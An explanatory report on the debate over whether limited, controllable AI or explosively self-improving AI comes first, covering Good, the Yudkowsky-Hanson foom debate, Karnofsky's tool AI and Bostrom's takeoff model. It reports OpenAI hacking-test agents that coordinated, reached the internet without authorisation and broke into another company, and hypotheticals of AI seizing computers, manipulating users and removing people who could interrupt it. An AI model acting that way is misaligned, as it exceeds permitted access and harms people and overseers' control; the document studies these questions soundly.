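# Whether limited, controllable AI or explosively self-improving AI comes first

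## What the question asks

People who forecast AI progress disagree about which kind of AI will first transform the world. Some expect limited tools and services that make people more productive and stay under their direction. Others expect an AI that gains great ability from little computing power or little research, or that improves itself. They think such a system is easier to build than a large collection of useful, well-behaved tools and will therefore arrive first, possibly by accident while its builders are aiming for something more modest.

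The argument goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. For most of the time since, both camps were arguing about systems that did not exist. By late 2026 AI companies were delegating a good part of their own research to AI, so there is now evidence on some of the disputed points.

### Two pictures

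The automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is an example of AI that people direct. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the phrase for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers often run several of these systems at once, and some of the systems start helpers of their own. People set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to go on. They also intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the systems completed successfully.

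In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and would normally have taken two to three days, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

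The other possibility is an AI that improves itself. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, traces this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 described an AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. For example, an AI might notice that its working memory is too small for research and expand it. This would make it a better researcher, and so better at finding the next improvement. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Yudkowsky thought reaching vastly superhuman ability could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. At the short end of that range, the AI would get there overnight, before anyone had tested the new system.

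Most of what AI companies now automate falls between the two. Lermen points out that present systems have no special insight into their own workings, so an AI that does AI research may mostly do what human researchers do, such as curating data, tuning parameters and improving the exercises that the next model trains on. Lermen expects this work on successors to speed up AI development substantially, but with slower feedback than if an AI could read and edit its own mind.

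Nearly all of these systems are built on language models. A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers that predicts text. Developers first train it on a huge amount of writing, much of it from the internet. The network predicts the next fragment of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. Developers then train it on human experts' demonstrations of good answers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that more recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models attempting problems and learning from whether they succeed. Further training also gets models to form their own chains of thought. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), the first results that made OpenAI confident it could scale this up came in mid-2023. An agent is a language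 model running in a loop with tools. Given a goal, the model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command. An agent can also pass parts of the work to other agents. Developers choose the data and the rewards but don't program the resulting behaviour line by line, so they test the model to find out how it behaves.

### What counts as transformative

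The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since that leaves plenty of room for judgment, he added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would do:

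- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a change itself.

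Karnofsky put the chance of this happening within twenty years at 10% or more.

Readers tend to take "transformative" to mean a smaller change than intended. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, suspected that this was partly because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did from the Black Death, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. A technology that made offices considerably more efficient would fall well short of being transformative in this sense.

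The definition specifies the effects an AI must have but leaves the kind of AI open. An AI that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough, even if it lacked most human abilities. If the definition required superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, it would rule out limited systems and leave little to argue about.

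### The vocabulary of self-improvement

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions published between 1965 and 2026 and found that most of the terms coined on this subject never reappear in anyone else's work. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on, and it causes the most confusion.

Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for any case where AI helps make AI, while others use it only for AI that does the whole job alone, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research, which would include AI-written code. A month later, Anthropic reserved it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and added that "we are not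 there yet". OpenAI writes of progress toward "RSI" and uses "full RSI" for the end point. Lermen would narrow the term further, to Yudkowsky's program that rewrites itself.

*Iron Makes Iron* (Ball 2026) distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Ball considers this the historical norm. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as he knows has never happened. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a similar line between "prosaic" and "maximalist" self-improvement in a passage that Cunningham collected.

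This report uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to mean that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, with or without people in the loop. It uses "fully autonomous" for cases where AI does this alone. Programmers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code behind the next, so under the broad definition the process is already under way, and its existence doesn't settle which kind of AI comes first. The two camps disagree about how much the process speeds up AI development.

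If AI speeds up AI research enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Better hardware and better software could both contribute to one. A software-only explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code on a fixed stock of chips. It gets more attention than the hardware kind because of its shorter generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI to the improved AI it helps to build. Improved software can be used to develop the next version almost immediately, whereas new hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction. Even so, Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Researchers also need compute, the computing power used to train AI, run it and test research ideas, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many ideas they can test.

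Better AI amounts to a larger research workforce, but new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on which effect is stronger. The returns to research effort, written *r*, measure the balance between them. Suppose every round of improvement doubles the effective workforce. If each round needs twice as much work as the last, it takes the same time and progress holds steady (*r* = 1). If each round needs only one and a half times as much work, it takes three quarters as long as the last and progress accelerates (*r* above 1). If each round needs three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long and progress fades (*r* below 1). The example assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else, such as compute, limits progress, and both assumptions are contentious.

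### Three questions that people run together

The debate involves three separate questions: whether the first transformative AI will be limited or general, whether its ability will grow gradually or jump, and whether people will keep control. An answer to one leaves the other two largely open, but the camps tend to answer all three together. One camp argues that AI will be limited, improve gradually and stay under control, while the other argues that it will be general, improve suddenly and escape control.

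A limited system, as opposed to a general one, is an AI restricted in scope, autonomy or ability, which people use as a tool or service. An AI needs only one of these restrictions to count as limited. A language model, for example, has an extremely broad scope but very little autonomy in many uses. A forecaster who predicted narrow products and one who predicted obedient assistants could therefore disagree about whether the same model shows that the limited camp was right.

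Whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden is a question about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Fortune (2026) contrasts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who describes the change beginning while daily life still seems normal, with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who describes an unmistakable break. A gradual takeoff can still be fast, though the standard terms "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff" obscure this. The researcher Paul Christiano, who leans toward the gradual view, proposed a test: world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, Alexander notes, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one requires 100%, so an economy could pass Christiano's test and still become unrecognisable within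 a decade.

Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, weakly expected a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time on average than a sudden one. In a smooth takeoff, capable precursors can speed up research along the way, which can't happen if progress depends on one sudden breakthrough.

A steady trend can also feel like a jump to the people living through it. In Alexander's example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Two observers could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the change was sudden.

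An AI is controllable if its operators can predict, correct and stop its behaviour. A general AI can meet this definition. Claude writes code, runs experiments and investigates open-ended problems, and the engineer with the crashing jobs still got the requested fix. Nor does a narrow assignment guarantee control. In 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on tests of hacking ability, in isolation from one another. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information. OpenAI's researchers had not anticipated this, but an expert told Fortune that the agents were still trying to complete their assigned task and that OpenAI could shut them down. Control is therefore a matter of degree, since operators may be able to stop behaviour that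 they failed to predict.

### Why the order matters

If limited systems come first and improve gradually, people find out what is coming before it gets dangerous. Alexander says they could then test AIs slightly below human level to see how they respond, win government support, and correct mistakes along the way instead of having to get everything right in advance. If AI capabilities jumped suddenly, the conventional view would still be that transformative AI was thirty years away on the day it arrived. Any theory needed to make it safe would have to exist already, developed without trial and error on similar systems.

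The answer affects what someone worried about AI should do today. Someone who expects a sudden jump should put most of their effort into getting the technical details right beforehand, while someone who expects gradual progress should put more effort into building the capacity to steer governments and companies.

A drawback of the gradual path is that many companies and states would be competing throughout, and Alexander expects the competition itself to affect the outcome more than any one of them would. After a jump, whoever had the first system would be in charge of the process, assuming they could control the system. That could go well if they were careful, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power in one place. Chan and colleagues list the erosion of checks on power among the main dangers of an intelligence explosion.

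The value of a given delay depends on the threat. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI might speed them up about equally. Defence is at a greater disadvantage in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and administer it to one person at a time. The order of developments therefore matters even among limited systems, because a model that can help design pathogens might arrive before adequate safeguards against its misuse.

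Limited systems also give people time to prepare only if more powerful ones don't soon follow, and a limited system that is good at AI research shortens the gap. Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls at about today's level and today's systems spread through the economy, which would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still choose the directions and judge the results, and the gains compound. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the pace depends largely on how much compute is available. Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely and that its own evidence points to the second, in which systems are still limited and directed by people, but there is far less time to prepare.

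## 1965–2013: The case that a self-improving system is the easier target

AI that builds its own successors comes last in Anthropic's three futures, but an older line of argument holds that it will come first. A self-improving AI might take a long time to build even if it would advance very fast once it existed, so arguments about its speed don't settle the order. Showing that it will arrive first requires showing that it is easier to build than a broad set of capable, well-behaved tools. Most of the arguments from 1965 to 2013 are about speed, though a few bear on difficulty.

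### Good's premises

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, wrote about the idea several times. In his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) guessed that machines would overtake people at about the point where a machine could program itself. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. People cite the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

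It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

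The first steps of Good's argument are close to true by definition, but the step to an explosion isn't. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the gains halve each time: 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The machines would keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that requires the gains to hold up over many rounds, and he offered no argument that they would.

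Good addressed the difficulty of building the first machine in a separate premise, which he introduced almost in passing. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This premise matters most to the question of which AI comes first because, if it is right, human-level machines would hardly be a separate stage.

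His reason, given in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), was that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million, less than a tenth of a percent, were in human form. He therefore suggested that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One could then probably build a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

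The argument assumes that whatever took evolution little time will cost an engineer little money. Even if that is true, nearly all the difficulty lies in building a machine as intelligent as a lizard, and Good's dates suggest that he underestimated it. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the first ultraintelligent machine, and in 1965 he still thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the century.

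Good also expected useful machines to come before ultraintelligent ones. Until then, he thought, people and computers working very closely together would perform the best intellectual feats. He needed those feats to attract funding, because simulating a brain at ten dollars a neuron might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would pay even a small fraction of that without seeing the machine first. He hoped their joint achievements by about 1980 would bring in the grants. He didn't expect machine intelligence to have a ceiling, but if it did, we would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating and similar work. He thought these would still transform science and trade.

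### A seed instead of a finished mind

Good's explosion begins with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. In Yudkowsky's version, a small team only has to write a "seed AI", a program just good enough at improving itself that each improvement leads to the next. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Yudkowsky set this out in late 2008 and the economist Robin Hanson disputed it. They used "foom" to mean an AI becoming far more capable than anything around it within weeks or hours.

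At first the programmers make all the improvements, because a young AI that had to improve itself would stall almost immediately. The route that worried Yudkowsky most doesn't require anyone to intend a superintelligence or know how to build one. It begins with programmers who find tricks that work without really understanding why. They produce a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It crosses the threshold for sustained self-improvement, reaches the level of a very smart human, works out how intelligence works, and then quickly becomes superintelligent.

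The argument treats self-improvement like compound interest. Natural selection produced the human brain, which then stayed roughly the same while people accumulated knowledge. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms improves the system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total collected grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, the investment grows in proportion to its size, *dy/dt* = *my*, which makes the growth exponential. Over fifty years, a $100 bond at 10% pays $500 in interest if the owner spends it, but grows to about $11,700 if the owner reinvests it.

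He didn't think anyone could solve such equations for a real AI. His qualitative conclusion was that a process that feeds on itself should either peter out or explode. For it to grow at a pace people could follow, the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely.

The self-improving programs Yudkowsky could point to had all stopped improving. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers run) can optimise itself once and become perhaps 50% faster, but then it has nothing left to improve. Eurisko, an AI program by Douglas Lenat, modified some of its own rules of thumb. The new rules worked better and produced a few further changes before progress stalled. Yudkowsky thought this happened because both programs were far weaker than the people who wrote them.

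That is reasonable, but it requires a much stronger seed. Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff to begin when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do it, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He thought this would happen at around the time the AI could handle whatever humans handle, though it might reach that point through a cascade that began at a lower level of ability. By that standard, the seed is nearly a human-level scientist, which would be hard for a small team to build.

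### From ape to human

Yudkowsky thought the distance might be short anyway, mainly because of another argument from evolution. By his figure, chimpanzees and humans share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have similar gross anatomy. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. The difference in what the two species can build is far out of proportion to these physical differences. A machine might likewise go from mediocre to astonishing after a few final changes to its design.

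This does bear on difficulty. Suppose engineers build a system about as intelligent as a chimpanzee, which has little commercial value. If only a small step separates it from a transformative system, there are few useful products to build in between.

Yudkowsky said that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold. The two lineages separated long enough ago for a lot of complex adaptation to have happened since. The decisive change might also have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity, in which case he wouldn't expect AI to make the same jump. Christiano later objected that evolution, unlike AI developers, hadn't been selecting for technological ability. The chimpanzee brain also took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so the short final step to the human brain doesn't show that the whole process was quick. In 2008, according to Yudkowsky,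 "mainly *nothing*" happened when researchers pushed on their designs for general AI.

### A pile of uranium

He used the nuclear chain reaction to illustrate how gradual work can cross a threshold. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases further neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is 0.9994, 1,000 neutrons fall to about 550 after 1,000 generations and to two or three after 10,000. Adding one more layer of bricks to the reactor pile can raise *k* to 1.0006, and the same 1,000 neutrons then grow to about 1,800 after 1,000 generations and about 400,000 after 10,000.

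The figure of 1.0006 comes from the first self-sustaining artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recounts that the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes, by which time it had grown about 16,000-fold. Growth was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when fission products break down. The rest, called prompt neutrons, gave a *k* of only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction on their own. If prompt neutrons alone had given the same multiplication factor of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, because the generation time would have been about 1,200 times shorter.

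Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Someone who stacked bricks out of curiosity and expected the readings to continue as before would have had no such warning. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were in that position because nobody understood intelligence the way Fermi understood neutrons.

So the pile makes an accidental arrival easier to believe, but it doesn't show how far away the threshold for AI is, which is what the argument about difficulty is about. Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy, and the analogy is loose. A constant *k* above 1 gives a constant doubling time, which corresponds to returns to research effort of *r* = 1, or steady progress. Improvements to an AI may well get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, whereas neutrons, at least at this scale, don't get harder to produce.

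### One missing insight

Yudkowsky also thought that computers were already powerful enough for AI and that researchers lacked the key insight. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a processor in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second. He suspected that a desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's. He called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it". If he was right, AI would become much more capable as soon as someone found the missing insight.

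More hardware could then add to the jump. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents computers legally, which gives it 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes the AI only ten times faster, it can finish the planned improvements in five years. Each later improvement also runs on the larger hardware and might push the AI past the threshold.

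The desktop estimate gives one reason to think a self-improving system is easier to reach. If a mind needs so little compute, a small group could build one before large companies had filled the world with useful tools. But the difficulty would then lie entirely in the insight, and nobody had a way to estimate how far off that was. The seized computers matter only to an AI that is already improving itself, so they would make it faster without making it easier to reach.

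### Hanson's replies

Hanson objected less to fast growth than to the idea that a single project could achieve it alone. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves its tools, uses them to make still better ones, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

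Hanson doubted that seeing modern software on a trip forward in time would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that good tools take a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which a large community of builders and users accumulates. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because his tools helped his team without changing their brains.

Hanson thinks minds are more like cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody worries that a genius will discover the deep theory of cities and design one that beats all the rest. A city works because people got a lot of details right, and a mind also has many parts that depend on one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) quotes Hanson's later summary of his nine years as an AI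 researcher, in which he says he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. To be much better at learning in general, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

Hanson took Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by entering an enormous number of everyday facts by hand, seriously for the same reason. Yudkowsky thought it contained words but almost no knowledge, and he wouldn't have feared it even on a computer the size of the moon. Even if he was right about Cyc, ability may still rest mostly on accumulated content. This is Hanson's strongest reply to the claim that a self-improving AI is easier to reach, because if so, a general one would come only after a long period of accumulation, and useful products would appear throughout that period.

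A second reply concerns how easily advances in AI spread. Hanson expected firms to copy one another, so that the whole economy would improve together. The first form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky replied that little leaked between AI programs. In 2008 nobody could buy what one program had learned and use it in another with a different design, so new programs had to learn from scratch. He allowed that this might change.

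The leaks affect who ends up in charge, but they don't make the process slow. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson himself predicted that the world economy would double between once a month and once a year.

Hanson also doubted that self-modification was as special as Yudkowsky claimed. If changes to the thinking process matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but as far as Hanson could tell, all three raised it by similar amounts. An AI that could change its own design might also not know which changes would help, and Eurisko's history fits this fairly well.

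### Returns on reinvested thinking

By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted to replace the competing analogies with a question from economics about how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it invests thinking in improving itself. Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec had already written growth equations for accelerating technology, but hardly anyone had tried to model Good's loop formally. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had pointed out Good's unstated assumption that any increase in a designer's intelligence produces a matching increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

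Yudkowsky described three possible answers. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further step needs many times more effort than the last, so gains grow only with the logarithm of the work. If an AI puts in 1,000 units of work and gains 3, reinvesting those 3 raises the gain only to 3.0013. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. Any single AI contributes little compared with seven billion people, and growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. In the "intelligence explosion", one system gets large returns quickly, because it can rewrite its software or acquire more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

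His main evidence for the explosion was again human evolution, which he now used to measure the returns on improving brains. He argued that better brains didn't need exponentially more effort, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People then developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do both, so he expected its abilities to grow much faster than ours.

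Chess offered a reason not to treat diminishing returns as strong evidence against self-improving AI. A program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rank, whereas people seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky explained the difference by saying that people search the regularities of the game, while the program searches the raw moves. Steeply diminishing returns may therefore reflect a crude method more than a hard problem.

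This evidence is suggestive but thin. Yudkowsky called his own comparison of evolutionary intervals "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison covers only one lineage, and if the search for better brains had stalled early in that lineage, nobody could have been around to study it. It also stops at the human level, while the dispute is about what happens from there. He presented the question as an open problem and did not expect a precise calculation.

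Returns mostly affect what happens after the AI exists. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) argues that *if* people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. But returns also affect how hard the seed is to build, because the higher they are, the weaker an AI can be and still get over the threshold. Strong evidence of high returns would therefore suggest that the seed is an easier target, and this is probably the best use an advocate could make of the 2013 argument.

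### Whether an AI would build its successor

All of this assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Good had considered a selfish machine that refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by getting larger.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) gives a better reason for an AI to refuse to improve itself. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act. The usual argument that powerful AI threatens people is that its makers can't guarantee it will share their goals, and an AI that builds a more capable AI has the same problem.

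In his example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes out of training with a preference for bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to prefer that. It makes more paper clips, but the first AI sees it as a rival that wastes metal. Good's remedy doesn't help, because an AI that retrains itself may also end up with different goals. Faster hardware would be less risky, but it might mean building a semiconductor factory, which people would be more likely to notice.

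The outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and passing on its goals reliably. Salib considers all six possible orders. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, since ordinary moviegoers already do, and passing on goals reliably is the hardest, since nobody can do it. If AI acquires the easier abilities first, it will understand the danger before it can improve itself, and will wait until it can do so safely. He therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

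Yudkowsky's accidental route requires a fast but fairly unintelligent program to improve itself before it understands what it is risking. Salib considers this unlikely, arguing that deliberate self-improvement already requires all the abilities needed to see the danger. Even if it happened, he expects the program would stop improving itself once it understood.

But the AI may not get to decide whether it is improved. Salib concedes that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, or do it with narrow, tool-like systems that have no awareness of their own situation, which he calls a serious danger. When AI companies delegate research to a model today, people also choose the goal, and the model works on its successor because it was assigned to. Salib's objection is therefore much weaker when a company orders the improvement than when an AI starts improving itself unprompted.

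### Easier than a set of tools

Only one of Yudkowsky's arguments directly compares a general system with a collection of limited ones. He wrote in the 2008 posts that a human skill is the product of many specialised parts of the brain that pass information to one another, so humanlike performance in a single field would be like a world economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He accepted that a chess computer could beat the world champion in its own narrow, inhuman way, but he didn't expect a machine to do biology research as people do without a whole mind that could learn many other jobs too.

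If that is right, a set of expert tools isn't an easier first step, because anyone who can build one is close to building the general system. Hanson answered, in their exchange about Cyc, that computers already did many things nobody could train a chimpanzee to do, so it made sense to develop whichever weak abilities seemed most likely to lead to stronger ones.

The toaster argument is a serious reason to expect general AI early, but not to expect AI that improves itself or escapes human direction. A system can be able to learn any job and still do only the jobs people give it. The rest of Yudkowsky's claim required a low threshold for self-improvement, and his evidence for that was a comparison with chimpanzees and a guess about desktop computers.

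He said what would count against his view. One possibility was that programmers with partial insight would push an AI more or less smoothly up to average human ability while it remained unable to do AI theory. He thought this less likely than the accidental route but couldn't rule it out. He did rule out that programmers could keep pushing such an AI past the smartest humans without an explosion and without the AI having any insight into its own workings. He also ruled out what he took to be Hanson's forecast, in which a large population of specialised AIs trade skills with one another and the economy as a whole grows faster, but no single AI is more competent than a person overall.

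## 2012–2019: The case that useful AI will be a tool or a service

Yudkowsky ruled out the forecast that many specialised AIs would outperform any single one. Its fullest defence came in 2019, but Karnofsky, then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a simpler challenge first. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, seemed to simply assume that a general AI would be an agent.

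### A map program for everything

Google Maps compares routes, scores them on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and nothing about how the program works would lead it to trick anyone. Karnofsky thought a far more capable program could work the same way. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action and its likely consequences, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can choose to build the tool.

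He thought they could do this with nearly all existing software. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent on air, but it could as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each. Software kept getting better at giving answers in new fields, so he expected general AI to take this form too. A tool in this sense can be as broad as any agent, and it counts as a limited system only because it has little or no autonomy.

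Karnofsky expected the ability to self-improve to arrive with strong general ability or after it, so any program that could improve itself would already be extremely useful as a tool. This fits Yudkowsky's standard for a "seed AI", which had to be about as good at AI theory as human researchers. Karnofsky added that self-improvement doesn't require an agent, because developers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement, stop, and end up with a better tool.

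If the tool needed more data, it could report what to collect and why. People could then let it skip the reviews that proved unnecessary. This is sensible engineering, but each skipped review makes the tool slightly more like an agent. Karnofsky's answer to the worry about races has a similar weakness. He wrote that a team that released an agent to gain power would be ignoring conventional caution, so the remedy was security measures to prevent this. That may be good policy, but it gives no reason to expect tools to come first.

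### What the two steps leave out

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) argued that most of the difficulty is hidden in both steps. On hard problems no program can check every possible action, so its answer depends on how it searches. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, for which it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People managed this by inventing a better method and running it on computers. A planner that outdid them would also need to do original computer science and write its own code. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone could build such a planner without it improving itself.

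Displaying the answer in a form that users can check is also hard. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason for the move was a tree of billions of move sequences. If a program reported that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, its users might have to take this on faith.

Asking for plans that users understand creates another problem, because the program then chooses its words for their effect on the user and can change the world just by displaying text. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and close, because it has predicted that the patient will commit suicide on reading this, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

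The post *Tools want to become agents* adds that an owner's resources include the AI itself. A tool asked for the best plan might therefore recommend that its owner let it act.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how much software consults them because the software they see is the kind that does. This is his best argument about the forecast, since it rests on what engineers build. But all of those programs are narrow, so they show that engineers readily drop the approval step, but not whether they would also drop limits on scope.

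### Effort divided by resistance

The essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the economy contains too many tasks to write special software for each one. Bostrom added that some of the tasks would change before anyone had finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would therefore be very valuable. Writing software is one of those tasks, and Bostrom thought an AI that could do it well enough could set off an intelligence explosion.

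He also doubted that a tool would stay a tool. A program with a powerful enough search might produce a plan that starts by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it. He thought that if this could happen by accident, it would be better to design the system as an agent from the start, so that its programmers can see its goals.

Bostrom's account of takeoff speed is a ratio:

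*dI/dt* = *O* / *R*

The left side is the rate at which the system's intelligence, *I*, increases. *O* is optimisation power, the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by quality. This effort can come from the project building the system, the rest of the world, or the system itself. *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement.

Suppose people put 10 units of effort a year into improving an AI system, and each point of ability takes 2 units. The system then gains 5 points a year. Now suppose it also works on its own improvement, contributing one unit of effort a year for each point of ability it has. When it reaches 10 points, it contributes as much as the people do, and the combined 20 units add 10 points a year. Bostrom calls this stage the crossover, because afterwards the system supplies most of the effort. How fast it improves from then on depends on recalcitrance,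 which is how much effort each further point takes.

| Ability | Points gained per year if recalcitrance stays at 2 | If it rises in proportion to ability | If it falls in inverse proportion to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 30 | 6 | 150 |
| 90 | 50 | 5.6 | 450 |

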